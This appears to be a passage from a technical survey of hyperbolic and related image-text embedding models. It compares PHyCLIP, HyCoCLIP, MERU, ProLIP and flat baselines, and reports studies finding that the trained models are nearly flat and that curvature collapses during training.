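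Dividing by 64 only changes the scale. Suppose one factor holds animals and another holds vehicles. "A dog" might lie 2 units from the origin in the first factor and at the origin in the second, "a car" the reverse, and "a dog in a car" 2 units from the origin in both. Adding the distances in each factor, before dividing by 64, puts the combined description 2 units from "a dog", 2 from "a car" and 4 from the origin, as the four-description example requires. Taking the square root of the summed squares instead would put it only 2.83 units from the origin, so the first missing object would add 2 to the distance and the second only 0.83.

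This resembles a Boolean algebra, the algebra of statements that are either true or false. A Boolean description of a picture is a string of bits, one for each concept. Combining "dog" with "car" sets both bits to 1, and the distance between two descriptions is the number of bits that differ. PHyCLIP replaces each bit with a position in a separate hyperbolic space, called a factor, which can record whether an animal is a mammal, a dog or a corgi. Training doesn't specify which factor should hold which concepts, but Yoshikawa and Matsubara found one that responds mainly to mammals and another that responds mainly to vehicles.

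Each factor also has its own entailment cones, and PHyCLIP trains HyCoCLIP's four relations in every factor. A saturated cone is a defect in MERU, but it can be useful here because "a dog" should barely constrain the vehicle factor, and a point near that factor's origin has a cone of maximum width.

The proof that a summed distance can reproduce a Boolean algebra holds for factors of any geometry, including flat ones. Summing distances also lets the earlier flat construction, which has one coordinate for each edge of a tree, reproduce the tree distances exactly. Hyperbolic factors can reduce the number of dimensions needed, but Yoshikawa and Matsubara did not test 64 flat factors with summed distances.

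### What PHyCLIP gains

They trained all models with the base encoder on the 14.0 million GRIT pairs that were still online, with 26.6 million boxes. The main results are averages over three runs.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | Food-101 (%) | COCO, caption to image | COCO, image to caption | WordNet error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38.9 | 51.2 | 56.3 | 70.3 | 3.75 |
| CLIP, boxes as extra pairs | 38.8 | 51.1 | 56.2 | 70.4 | 3.74 |
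| HyCoCLIP | 43.8 | 52.6 | 57.1 | 69.5 | 3.32 |
| PHyCLIP | 44.3 | 57.3 | 58.0 | 70.9 | 3.29 |
| 64 factors, root of summed squares | 43.3 | 53.4 | 57.1 | 70.5 | 3.37 |
| Mixed curvature | 39.3 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 70.8 | 3.71 |

PHyCLIP scores 5.4 points higher than CLIP on ImageNet, and HyCoCLIP, which uses the same boxes in one hyperbolic space, scores 4.9 points higher. The product of spaces therefore adds half a point on ImageNet. It also adds about a point in retrieval and 4.6 points on Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes. PHyCLIP's mistakes on ImageNet are no milder than HyCoCLIP's, since both models' wrong answers are on average about 5.9 WordNet steps from the correct label.

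The way of combining the distances seems to matter. With the root of summed squares, the 64 factors lose their advantage over HyCoCLIP in classification and image retrieval. Using only the largest of the 64 distances reduces ImageNet accuracy to 6.6%. The number of factors matters less, as ImageNet accuracy stays between 43.9% and 44.4% with 8 to 128 factors.

PHyCLIP should do best on tests of composition, in which a model must tell a true caption from a slightly altered one. In the preprint of *PHyCLIP* (Yoshikawa and Matsubara, 2025), it led HyCoCLIP by 5.1 to 8.8 points when one object had been replaced, depending on the object's size and position. In the final version, which used three runs for each model, the lead was 0.6 to 2.6 points. On SugarCrepe, a broader test of the same kind, the lead fell from 1.3 points to 0.3. Most of the apparent advantage in composition therefore came from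 variation between runs.

PHyCLIP scored 57.4% on the part of SugarCrepe that swaps two objects in a caption, better than HyCoCLIP's 54.7% but worse than the 60.5% of CLIP without boxes. It also scored lower than CLIP when the relation between objects changed. These weaknesses fit the Boolean analogy, because "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" set the same bits.

### Attributes and objects in three geometries

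Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality with Primitives*, tested composition in already trained models. The task was to recognise a new combination, such as a sliced banana, given images of sliced bread and whole bananas. They represented each attribute and object by a "primitive", an average of the embeddings of images with that label. An image's score for "sliced banana" is its similarity to "sliced" plus its similarity to "banana".

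They computed the averages in two ways. The first uses the logarithmic map to move all embeddings to a flat tangent space at the dataset's mean, averages them there, and compares directions. The second averages them on the curved surface and uses the model's own similarity measure. Both use labelled images but no cones or other asymmetric quantities.

Scoring the two primitives separately usually worked better than first adding them into one vector for the pair. On MIT-States, which has 28,175 possible combinations, the score rose from 4.8% to 6.6% for CLIP, from 3.6% to 6.6% for MERU, and from 6.6% to 8.2% for DINOv2, a model with flat embeddings that learned from images without text. The exception was UT-Zappos, a dataset of shoes whose embeddings vary little.

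The next table compares base-size models trained on GRIT. The first four rows give the harmonic mean of the accuracies on familiar and new combinations, using tangent-space primitives. The remaining rows give accuracy on the group of images where the model does worst, using only object primitives. Waterbirds contains birds on typical and atypical backgrounds, and CelebA contains portraits.

| Test (%) | CLIP | MERU | HyCoCLIP |
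|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | 6.6 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| VAW-CZSL | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Clothing16K | 89.3 | 88.7 | 88.8 |
| UT-Zappos | 9.0 | 9.0 | 5.9 |
| Waterbirds, tangent-space averages | 64.4 | 39.0 | 38.3 |
| Waterbirds, averages on the surface | 64.4 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| CelebA, tangent-space averages | 74.8 | 59.6 | 57.3 |
| CelebA, averages on the surface | 74.7 | 80.3 | 79.7 |

Vaish and colleagues attribute differences between these models mainly to geometry, because the models share an architecture and a training corpus. But HyCoCLIP was also trained on GRIT's boxes, which could explain its lead on MIT-States. Comparing CLIP with MERU is fairer, and those two hardly differ in recognising combinations.

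The choice of averaging method strongly affects the hyperbolic models. Vaish and colleagues suggest that the flat approximation misses how these models arrange concepts by radius. But the two methods also score similarity differently, and a tangent space should be a good approximation if the embeddings lie in a nearly flat region. The scoring rule may therefore matter more than the curvature.

### Spheres and mixed curvature

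A sphere has no natural root, so a spherical model needs a chosen reference point or axis to express which concept is more general. Vaish and colleagues used the mean of the dataset for CLIP. Chou and Alam compared spherical and hyperbolic embeddings with flat embeddings of variable length, which already have a reference point at the origin.

Mixed-curvature models combine several geometries in one embedding. The hyperbolic part can express order through radius and cones, while the other parts can hold relations that are not hierarchical. Yoshikawa and Matsubara tested a version with 256 flat, 128 hyperbolic and 128 spherical dimensions, combining the distances by the root of summed squares. On ImageNet, it scored close to CLIP and well below HyCoCLIP (see the PHyCLIP table). This was a single configuration, and the root of summed squares had also hurt the model with purely hyperbolic factors.

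### Concepts as regions or distributions

A model can also express generality by giving each concept a region that contains its instances. Order embeddings and entailment cones do this, but the region can also be a box in flat space, with a lower and an upper limit in each dimension. These are not the bounding boxes drawn on images. "Animal" is above "dog" if its box contains the box of "dog". Containment is asymmetric and transitive, and it allows a concept to have several parents, because the overlap of the "dog" and "car" boxes is itself a box that can hold pictures that show both. Disk embeddings use balls instead of boxes. Yoshikawa and Matsubara note that there is less theoretical work on how well such regions represent composition than on hyperbolic embeddings of trees. Their experiments include cones but not boxes or balls.

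*Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProLIP, which represents each image or caption as a Gaussian distribution instead of a point. The encoder produces a mean of length one, as in CLIP, and an additional input token yields a variance for every dimension. A vague caption such as "photo" should have a wide distribution that covers many images. The contrastive loss compares the means and subtracts half the total variance from their similarity.

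A separate inclusion loss provides the asymmetry. For distributions with densities p₁ and p₂, it tests whether the first lies inside the second by computing

$$\mathcal{H} = \log\int p_1^2\,p_2\,dx - \log\int p_1\,p_2^2\,dx$$

and treating a positive value as inclusion. In one dimension, with variances s and t and means δ apart, the integrals give

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{t(t+2s)}{s(s+2t)} + \frac{\delta^2\,(t-s)}{(s+2t)(t+2s)}$$

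Both terms are positive exactly when t is larger than s, so the sign depends only on which distribution is wider. With variances of 1 and 4, the value is 0.49 if the means coincide and 6.05 if they are 10 apart, where the distributions barely overlap. In several dimensions the values add up, so a text with a larger variance than an image in every dimension passes the test even if it does not describe that image. The contrastive loss has to bring the means of matching images and texts together. Variance plays the same role here as radius in hyperbolic models.

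Chun and colleagues train ProLIP on two kinds of inclusion. The first is between texts and images: a caption's distribution should include that of its image. A model can achieve this by giving all texts larger variances than all images, much as MERU can move all texts towards the origin. The second applies within images and within texts. Training hides 75% of an image's patches or a caption's tokens, and the distribution of the incomplete version should include that of the original. ProLIP therefore gets its part-whole pairs without GLIP, boxes or phrases, so region data cannot explain its results.

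After training on 1.28 billion samples, ProLIP reached 67.8% on ImageNet, compared with 67.2% for CLIP trained on the same amount of data. ProLIP averaged 57.9% over 38 tasks, compared with 57.1% for CLIP, and 53.0% over three retrieval tasks, compared with 53.4%. These scores are far higher than those of the GRIT-trained hyperbolic models, mainly because the training set was larger.

On HierarCaps, more general captions tended to have larger variances. When Chun and colleagues compared photographs with segments cut from them, more than 70% of the photographs passed the inclusion test at each segment level, compared with 50% expected by chance.

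They also tried traversal, moving from the text nearest an image towards a root and retrieving the captions nearest to each point. With an empty caption as the root, 28.4% of the captions ProLIP retrieved were correct, compared with 25.0% for CLIP. ProLIP's figure rose to 35.9% when the root was the average of the empty caption and the text that most included the image. CLIP did not have an image-specific root, so part of this larger gain over CLIP may come from the better root rather than from the distributions.

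## Whether trained models use the curvature and the cones

A hyperbolic model gains nothing from its curvature if its embeddings stay in the nearly flat region around the origin. Benchmark comparisons with CLIP cannot show whether this happens, but three studies tested the role of curvature more directly. In 2024, Chou and Alam trained spherical, flat and hyperbolic models under matched settings. In July 2026, Kim and colleagues measured how far existing models' embeddings lie from the origin. In November 2026, Byrman and colleagues removed the exponential map from trained models, then trained new models without it.

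### Measuring distortion

An embedding at distance r from the origin has spatial norm ρ = sinh(√c · r)/√c, so its scaled radius is u = √c · ρ = sinh(√c · r). The circle through it, centred on the origin, has circumference 2πρ, whereas a flat circle of radius r has circumference 2πr. The ratio of the two is the local distortion:

$$H(u) = \frac{\rho}{r} = \frac{u}{\operatorname{arcsinh}(u)}$$

The exponential map also stretches short distances at right angles to the radius by this factor, but leaves distances along the radius unchanged. The table shows the stretch for several values of u. It also gives the distance between two leaves of a tree in perpendicular directions, as a fraction of the path between them through the root. In flat space this fraction is always 0.71.

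| Scaled radius u | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 1 | 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch, H(u) − 1 | 0.7% | 2.2% | 10% | 13.5% | 81% |
| Distance between leaves / path through the root | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Kim and colleagues use two markers above which they consider a model to be using hyperbolic geometry substantially: u = 0.84, where distortion is 10%, and u = 1. Neither is a sharp boundary, and both are lenient, because a model at u = 1 still gets little of the benefit that makes hyperbolic space attractive for trees.

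### Seven released models

Kim and colleagues audited seven released models: three sizes of MERU, two of HyCoCLIP and two of PHyCLIP. The curvature c had ended at its floor of 0.1 in all seven. Since large norms could compensate for a low c, they also measured u. PHyCLIP has 64 factors with separate curvatures, and its figures are for individual factors.

| Models | Mean u, texts | Mean u, images | Largest u, images | Largest stretch |
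|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERU | 0.17–0.19 | 0.26–0.28 | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| HyCoCLIP | 0.10–0.12 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.7% |
| PHyCLIP | 0.11–0.14 | 0.20–0.22 | 0.37 | 2.2% |

The largest u in the audit comes from a single factor of PHyCLIP for one of 500 ImageNet photographs. No model combines a low average with a few highly curved embeddings. In the base-size HyCoCLIP, the median photograph has a u of 0.201 and the highest has 0.206. To reach even 0.84 of the path length, the figure in the last column of the first table, a model would need a u about ten times the largest in the audit.

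The distortion H describes short sideways distances, so it could fail to reflect an effect on the distances between texts and images. To check this, Kim and colleagues compared the hyperbolic distance between embeddings with the straight-line distance between their space coordinates. In the base-size MERU and HyCoCLIP, the median ratio of the two distances was 0.998 to 0.999, and the distances differed by no more than 0.26% for 95% of the pairs.

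They later ran a smaller check on UNCHA, the successor to HyCoCLIP that ties radius to uncertainty. Photographs had a median u of 0.39 with the small encoder and 0.41 with the base encoder, higher than in any of the seven audited models. The stretch was still below 2.7%.

### Lowering the curvature floor

Since c ended at the floor in every released model, the floor could have determined the outcome. Kim and colleagues therefore trained MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP from scratch with the usual floor of 0.1 and with a floor of 0.001, changing nothing else. They used the part of GRIT that was still online in April 2026, which contained 13.1 million image-text pairs and 25.0 million boxes. Each run had 500,000 steps of 768 pairs, or about 29 passes through the data. The base-size models had three runs each, with different random seeds, and the small models had one.

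The table gives averages for the base-size models. The last three columns show the change in score, in percentage points, after lowering the floor, with the standard deviation across seeds. Retrieval counts correct matches in the top five.

| Model | c | Norm ρ of images | u of images | ImageNet | COCO, caption to image | COCO, image to caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERU | 0.1 → 0.029 | 0.94 → 1.05 | 0.30 → 0.18 | −0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.5 | −0.5 ± 0.2 |
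| HyCoCLIP | 0.1 → 0.009 | 0.64 → 2.02 | 0.20 → 0.19 | −0.4 ± 0.3 | +1.0 ± 0.6 | +1.6 ± 0.4 |
| PHyCLIP | 0.1 → 0.014 | 0.65 → 1.56 | 0.21 → 0.19 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | +0.6 ± 0.2 | +0.6 ± 0.5 |

With the lower floor, c fell further in all three models but stopped well above 0.001. In HyCoCLIP, the norms more than tripled and almost exactly offset the drop in c, so u barely changed. In MERU, the norms grew only slightly, and the model became even flatter. No embedding in any run came near u = 1.

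Accuracy changed little, and HyCoCLIP's retrieval improved even though c had fallen to less than a tenth of its usual value. The WordNet error rose slightly, by 0.05 to 0.08 steps from a base of about 3.3 to 3.9. Flatter geometry does not obviously explain this increase, because HyCoCLIP's error rose the most although its u hardly changed, while MERU's error rose less although its u fell by 40%.

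The experiment shows that the floor kept c higher than it would otherwise have been, so it did not keep these models out of the strongly curved region. The training code allowed c to rise as far as 10, and the encoders could have produced longer vectors at any curvature. The reasons c falls depend on the losses.

### Saturated cones

Almost all texts in the audited models have a u of 0.2 or less, so their cones are saturated, with the maximum half-aperture of 90°. About 98% of caption cones were saturated in MERU, and 99% to 100% in HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP.

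A common way to check entailment is the violation rate, the share of true pairs in which the specific item lies outside the general item's cone. The rate is very low in some of these models, such as the released HyCoCLIP, where only 0.4% of photographs lie outside their own caption's cone. But saturated cones can produce a low rate even when the model has learned no order, so Kim and colleagues added a shuffle control, which randomly re-matches the pairs and repeats the measurement. The table shows the result for the base-size HyCoCLIP they trained themselves.

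| General item, specific item | Usual floor: true pairs inside (%) | Usual floor: re-matched pairs inside (%) | Lower floor: true pairs inside (%) | Lower floor: re-matched pairs inside (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption, photograph | 100.0 | 2.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Phrase, crop | 100.0 | 38.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Phrase, caption | 51.6 | 0.6 | 83.6 | 34.5 |
| Crop, photograph | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

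With the lower floor, a caption's cone contains essentially every photograph, so a violation rate of zero does not show that the model can tell the photographs a caption describes from those it does not. With the usual floor, the cones are also saturated, but they mostly exclude photographs that the caption does not describe.

The difference comes from the one condition that a fully open cone still imposes, that the photograph lie beyond a plane through the caption. In nearly flat space, this means

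$$\rho_{\text{image}} \cos\theta > \rho_{\text{text}}$$

where θ is the angle between their directions from the origin. With the usual floor, captions have an average norm of 0.38 and photographs 0.64, so a typical photograph is inside the cone if its direction is within about 53° of the caption's. With the lower floor, the averages are 1.52 and 2.06, and the limit is about 43°. Even mismatched captions and photographs must therefore have fairly similar directions in that model.

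A fully open cone thus works like a threshold on the angle between a text and an image. The contrastive loss already reduces this angle for true pairs and increases it for false ones. The large gap between true and re-matched pairs in the first row shows that the model matches captions with photographs, but not that it has learned which concepts are more general.

Saturation does not guarantee a low violation rate either. In the released base-size MERU, 98% of caption cones were saturated, but 65% of the photographs lay outside their captions' cones. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to testing the model on GRIT when it had been trained on RedCaps. Their own base-size MERU, which they trained on GRIT, had violation rates of about 3%.

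The last row of the table shows a different failure. HyCoCLIP's loss is supposed to place each photograph inside the cone of its crop, but with the usual floor, none of the photographs is inside. Crops and photographs have almost the same average norm, 0.632 and 0.639. When two points are equally far from the origin in flat space, the exterior angle is 90° plus half the angle between their directions, so the photograph lies just outside even a fully open cone. The training loss does not penalize this because HyCoCLIP's factor of 1.2 raises the limit to as much as 108°, which allows the directions to differ by up to 36°.

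Kim and colleagues also tried a stricter version of this loss, with a multiplier of 0.7 instead of 1.2. It did not make the geometry more hyperbolic, since the curvature stayed at the floor and the photographs' u stayed at 0.20. If photographs had cones of their own, the saturated share would have risen from 11% to 26% in the base-size model and from 16% to 33% in the small one. Accuracy at finding images from captions fell 3.4 points with the base encoder and rose 1.4 points with the small one. Each model had only one run, so the effect on accuracy is uncertain.

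UNCHA's cones differ but do not work better. Its crops lie well above u = 0.2, so their cones are narrower than 90° and could in principle distinguish between concepts, but none of the photographs tested was inside the cone of its own crop. The cones of its captions and phrases were 94% to 98% saturated.

### Removing the exponential map

Byrman and colleagues trained MERU, HyCoCLIP, PHyCLIP and their own implementation of ARGENT. They compared three quantities before and after the exponential map: the distance between two embeddings, the exterior angle and the half-aperture. The training losses consist mainly of these quantities.

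The ratios for distances and exterior angles were close to 1 in all four models. The half-apertures of texts were identical before and after the map because both versions were saturated. The only visible difference was in the half-apertures of crops, where the ratio fell to 0.93. This difference arises at the edge of saturation. At a flat scaled length of 0.2, a flat cone is still fully open at 90°, but the exponential map raises the length to sinh 0.2, or 0.2013, which reduces the half-aperture to about 83°. At slightly greater lengths, the two versions agree again.

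They then deleted the map from the trained models and ranked images and texts by the flat distance between the encoders' output vectors. The retrieval scores in the table below are averages over COCO and Flickr30K, in both directions, for the top five and top ten results. The "flat twin" columns come from a further experiment, in which they trained each model again without curvature.

| Model and encoder | ImageNet, hyperbolic (%) | ImageNet, flat twin (%) | Retrieval, hyperbolic (%) | Retrieval, map deleted (%) | Retrieval, flat twin (%) |
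|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERU, ViT-S | 14.3 | 15.0 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| MERU, ViT-B | 16.7 | 17.2 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 50.0 |
| HyCoCLIP, ViT-S | 18.4 | 17.9 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 47.0 |
| HyCoCLIP, ViT-B | 19.9 | 21.2 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 53.3 |
| ARGENT, ViT-S | 18.1 | 17.6 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 49.6 |
| ARGENT, ViT-B | 19.6 | 20.7 | 52.6 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| PHyCLIP, ViT-S | 17.9 | 18.0 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| PHyCLIP, ViT-B | 20.1 | 20.5 | 52.4 | 52.6 | 53.5 |

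Deleting the map left ImageNet accuracy unchanged to one decimal place in all eight models. The average over 16 classification datasets changed by at most 0.09 points, and the score on any single dataset changed by at most 0.7. Each model's two scores come from the same trained network, so random variation between training runs does not affect the comparison.

PHyCLIP's average retrieval changed the most, by 0.23 points, but this may have little to do with curvature. Deleting the map also changed the scoring rule, because PHyCLIP's standard evaluation sums Lorentzian inner products over the 64 factors, which does not always give the same ranking as summing distances.

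The result also holds for models trained on more data. In the released base-size models, removing the map left ImageNet accuracy at 37.5% for MERU and 45.8% for HyCoCLIP. The largest change on any benchmark was in caption retrieval on Flickr30K, where MERU scored half a point higher without the map. Byrman and colleagues write that they did not repeat the test on PHyCLIP because its weights are unreleased, but Kim and colleagues audited two released versions.

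### Flat twins

Deleting the map after training cannot show whether curvature helped shape the encoders during training, so Byrman and colleagues trained a flat version of each model from scratch. It used the same data, encoders, losses, loss weights and schedule, but computed every distance and angle in flat space. It kept MERU's learned temperature and projection scales and had no curvature parameter. The researchers set the constant in the flat cone formula to 0.63 so that the cones would saturate at nearly the same distance from the origin as the hyperbolic model's cones at c = 0.1.

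In the hyperbolic models, the curvature parameter c fell to its minimum allowed value within the first tenth of training. The hyperbolic and flat versions had different radii, losses and temperatures during that period, but were almost indistinguishable afterwards. The flat models ended with the same distribution of radii, so the separation between texts near the origin and images further out does not depend on curvature.

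The flat twin had the higher average in six of eight classification comparisons and seven of eight retrieval comparisons. It also did better on 30 of the WordNet scores, which measure how serious a model's mistakes are, while the hyperbolic model did better on nine and one was tied. Byrman and colleagues do not conclude that flat space is better, since most differences are small. Some also depend on one dataset. For example, the small flat PHyCLIP loses its lead in average classification accuracy without EuroSAT's satellite images.

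The small HyCoCLIP is an exception. Its hyperbolic version was 3.1 points better at retrieval than its flat version, the largest gap in the experiment. With the base encoder, the flat version was ahead by 0.8 points. Each configuration had only one run, so we can't tell whether the small model benefited from its early training at higher curvature or the gap was due to chance. When Kim and colleagues trained the base-size HyCoCLIP three times with different seeds, its ImageNet accuracy ranged from 42.5% to 44.4%.

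This experiment included a flat version of HyCoCLIP trained with its full set of losses, which Pal and colleagues did not have when they introduced the model. With the base encoder, HyCoCLIP's lead over MERU on ImageNet was 3.2 points in hyperbolic space and 4.0 in flat space. With the small encoder, the lead was 4.1 points in hyperbolic space and 2.9 in flat space. Most of the gain from box supervision therefore remains without curvature.

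PHyCLIP with 64 flat factors, which Yoshikawa and Matsubara had not tested, did slightly better than the hyperbolic version with both encoders. The hyperbolic version might have been expected to do better, because each factor has only eight dimensions and on WordNet hyperbolic embeddings had their clearest advantage in spaces that small. But PHyCLIP's combined embedding has 512 dimensions, so it may not need the extra room that hyperbolic space offers.

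Kim and colleagues left open whether ARGENT's loss leads a model to use curvature. In this experiment, it did not. The curvature fell to its lower limit, as in the other models, and deleting the map changed average retrieval by no more than 0.1 points. ARGENT's flat twin was better at retrieval with both encoders, and at classification with the base encoder but not the small one. These results apply to Byrman and colleagues' implementation, which may differ from the original in details that the ARGENT paper does not specify.

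The main limitation is the small training set, Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), which provided about 3 million pairs, compared with 20.5 million in the original GRIT. The models reached only 14% to 21% on ImageNet. Byrman and colleagues expect that more data or longer training would only extend the nearly flat phase. The audit supports the geometric part of this prediction, because u also stayed low in models trained on 13.1 million pairs and in the released models. It did not include flat twins, so for most of these designs, it remains untested whether flat and hyperbolic models would perform equally well at that scale.

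### Spherical, flat and hyperbolic training

Chou and Alam had already tested MERU's design in a larger comparison. They trained on 12.3 million pairs from DataComp, a public collection of web images and captions. Each model processed 128 million examples. Their flat model, EuCLIP, measures similarity by negative squared distance and has a flat version of the entailment loss. The table shows zero-shot results for the ViT-B/16 encoder.

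| Model | Geometry | ImageNet (%) | Retrieval (%) | Average of 38 datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuCLIP | Flat | 35.17 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| CLIP | Spherical | 34.73 | 25.7 | 34.9 |
| MERU | Hyperbolic | 33.84 | 25.6 | 34.2 |

Besides its geometry, EuCLIP differs from MERU in using squared distance and in omitting the layer normalisation at the end of each encoder. This normalisation rescales every vector to a standard length before the final linear layer. CLIP loses nothing from it because CLIP discards embedding lengths anyway. Chou and Alam argue that it removes a degree of freedom in models that use length, because the linear layer can then only turn a sphere into an ellipsoid, on which a vector's direction determines its length. This argument is exact only if the linear layer keeps the number of dimensions the same, but restoring the normalisation did reduce EuCLIP's ImageNet accuracy,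 from 35.2% to 29.5%.

For the fairer comparison, they trained flat and hyperbolic models that shared these choices, using ViT-B/32, an encoder that needs less compute. The table shows the models' ImageNet accuracy.

| Similarity | Final layer normalisation | Entailment loss | Flat (%) | Hyperbolic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | No | Yes | 28.4 | 27.5 |
| Squared distance | No | No | 27.7 | 25.7 |
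| Distance | Yes | No | 25.1 | 24.6 |

The flat model scored 0.5 to 2.0 points higher in all three pairs and had the higher average over 38 datasets each time. Retrieval was nearly equal. With this encoder, CLIP reached 27.9% on ImageNet, the standard MERU recipe reached 26.9%, and EuCLIP reached 29.0%. Changing MERU's similarity measure and layer normalisation brought the hyperbolic model to 27.5%, so some of MERU's deficit comes from those two choices. The changed model was close to CLIP but still below the flat models with an entailment loss.

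All the hyperbolic models in these experiments ended at the curvature floor of 0.1, so the differences between geometries are hard to attribute to curvature at the end of training. They might come from the early phase, when the curvature was higher, or from chance, since Chou and Alam report only one score per model.

The ranking also depended on the amount of training. With a tenth as many examples, CLIP reached 5.0% on ImageNet, EuCLIP 3.5% and MERU 3.2%. Chou and Alam suggest that the sphere's tighter constraint on embeddings helps when data is scarce. Flat models still scored slightly higher than hyperbolic ones in the two matched pairs without an entailment loss, 4.2% to 4.1% and 4.5% to 4.2%.

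### Nearly flat models and the value of hyperbolic space

The evidence that these models are nearly flat is strong. It comes from direct measurements of released models, repeated training with two curvature floors, and a test in which deleting the exponential map had almost no effect. The evidence that curvature does not explain their accuracy is also fairly strong, though it relies more on small training runs. The models may still represent a hierarchy, since order embeddings do so in flat space. Whether an embedding's radius reflects its generality therefore needs separate tests.

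The audit and the flat twins do not show that hyperbolic geometry cannot help image-text models. Both compare a flat space with one that is almost flat, so similar performance is unsurprising and provides little evidence about a model whose embeddings remain at u = 1 or above. Earlier experiments with a fixed c do not settle the matter either, because the encoders can still lower u by shrinking their output vectors.

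The tested models are also similar to one another, with ordinary encoders and 512 dimensions in total. Hyperbolic embeddings have an advantage on WordNet in low dimensions, which could matter for an image-text model with much smaller embeddings. Networks with hyperbolic layers throughout might also behave differently.

Byrman and colleagues believe that hyperbolic models could perform much better with the right optimisation, but their experiments do not show this. Kim and colleagues ask that anyone who claims a hyperbolic hierarchy first show that training keeps the embeddings in the strongly curved region. A direct test of the geometry would keep u well above 1 throughout training and compare the result with a matching Euclidean model over several random seeds. None of the three studies includes such a test.

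## Why curvature falls during training

In MERU and its successors, the curvature parameter c starts at 1 and falls to its floor of 0.1 early in training. Kim and colleagues traced much of this fall to the entailment loss, the term meant to create the hierarchy. Flattening the space reduces that loss whether or not the model has learned which concepts are more general. They call this the low-curvature shortcut. But c also falls without the entailment loss, so the shortcut explains only part of the fall.

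### The low-curvature shortcut

Training can bring an image inside its caption's cone by moving the embeddings or by lowering c. The table shows the effect of changing only c when the encoders give a caption a flat vector of length 1 and its image a flat vector of length 2, with an angle of 30° between them.

| c | Half-aperture of the caption's cone | Exterior angle to the image | Angle outside the cone |
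|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8° | 76.8° | 67.0° |
| 0.25 | 22.6° | 59.7° | 37.1° |
| 0.1 | 38.5° | 56.2° | 17.7° |
| 0.03 | 90° | 54.5° | 0° |

Lowering c widens the cone and reduces the exterior angle until the image lies inside the cone, without any change to the encoders' outputs.

### How strongly each loss pushes on curvature

Kim and colleagues trained MERU and HyCoCLIP three times each with the base encoder. Every 250 steps while the curvature was falling, they measured the gradient of each loss with respect to log c, the form in which the models learn the curvature.

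The entailment gradient pushed c down at every measurement in all six runs. Its size was between 0.1 and 0.7, so cutting c by 10% would lower the entailment loss by roughly 0.01 to 0.07. The contrastive gradient was about 0.001. It mostly pushed c up while c was above 0.5, then became too small to have a reliable direction. The median ratio of the entailment gradient to the contrastive gradient ranged from 48 to 701 across the runs. The training objective multiplies the entailment loss by 0.2, which reduces these ratios to between 9.6 and 140.

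On average, c reached the floor after about 7,250 steps in HyCoCLIP and 7,500 in MERU, out of 500,000.

### Why the pressure fades

The shortcut becomes less effective as c falls, because a pair inside its cone has no penalty and therefore no gradient, and a cone already open to 90° cannot widen further. In MERU, the entailment gradient had dropped to about 0.001 once c was at the floor. In HyCoCLIP, it later rose again to about 0.1 and still pushed c downwards, which fits the finding that c falls further when the floor is lower.

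Even with the lower minimum, c stopped well above it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the stopping point depends on where cones saturate, which is at a scaled radius u of 2K, or 0.2 with the usual K of 0.1. Violated pairs push c down until u falls below that value, where the cones cannot widen further and most of the pressure on c disappears.

The evidence for this balance comes from image crops, whose cones are supposed to contain the full images. With the lower floor, crops ended just below the edge, at a u of 0.196 in HyCoCLIP and 0.187 to 0.188 in PHyCLIP. Captions and phrases ended further below it, between 0.12 and 0.16. MERU has no cones for images, so it provides no such evidence.

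Changing K would test the idea. The crops should end near u = 0.4 if K were 0.2, and near u = 1 if K were 0.5. Kim and colleagues did not run this experiment, and they caution that the crops' final position does not show that the balance is stable.

### Training without the entailment loss

If the shortcut were the only cause, c should stay high without the entailment loss. Kim and colleagues removed that loss from both models and trained each three times, for about 11,000 steps. The table shows averages over the runs, where c has reached the floor if it is at or below 0.105.

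| Model | Entailment loss | c at step 3,000 | c at step 5,000 | c at step 7,000 | Step at which c reaches the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERU | Yes | 0.570 | 0.237 | 0.115 | 7,500 |
| MERU | No | 0.761 | 0.423 | 0.237 | 10,233 |
| HyCoCLIP | Yes | 0.575 | 0.230 | 0.107 | 7,250 |
| HyCoCLIP | No | 0.766 | 0.422 | 0.230 | 9,833 |

Removing the loss delayed the fall by only about 2,600 to 2,700 steps, even though its gradient is much larger than the contrastive one. The optimiser largely explains this. These models use a version of Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size. How fast c changes therefore depends mainly on how consistently the gradient points in one direction, and much less on how large it is.

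The learning-rate schedule approximately limits how fast c can fall. A gradient that always pushed down with constant strength would bring c to 0.57 by step 3,000 and to 0.22 by step 5,000. With the entailment loss, c fell almost exactly that fast. Without it, log c fell at about half that speed, because the remaining gradient was weak but still pushed mostly downwards. The large ratios between the gradients show which loss mostly determined the direction of the push, but the difference in how fast c fell was much smaller than those ratios.

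The runs without the entailment loss also entered the strongly curved region for a time. The images' average u started at about 1.2, rose to between 1.6 and 1.7 around steps 1,300 to 1,800, and fell to about 0.34 by the end. At the peak, the space stretched short sideways distances by about 30%, compared with at most 2.2% in the released models. The remaining losses can therefore move a model into the strongly curved region without keeping it there.

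Kim and colleagues continued one run of each model to 40,000 steps. The scaled radius fell below 0.2 at around step 21,000 without slowing down and ended at 0.106 in MERU and 0.103 in HyCoCLIP. Since c was already at the floor, this decline came entirely from shrinking norms. The radius didn't stop at 0.2, which is consistent with this value mattering only when the entailment loss is active. However, these runs were much shorter than the 500,000-step runs in which the crops ended near 0.2.

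### Weight decay, temperature and precision

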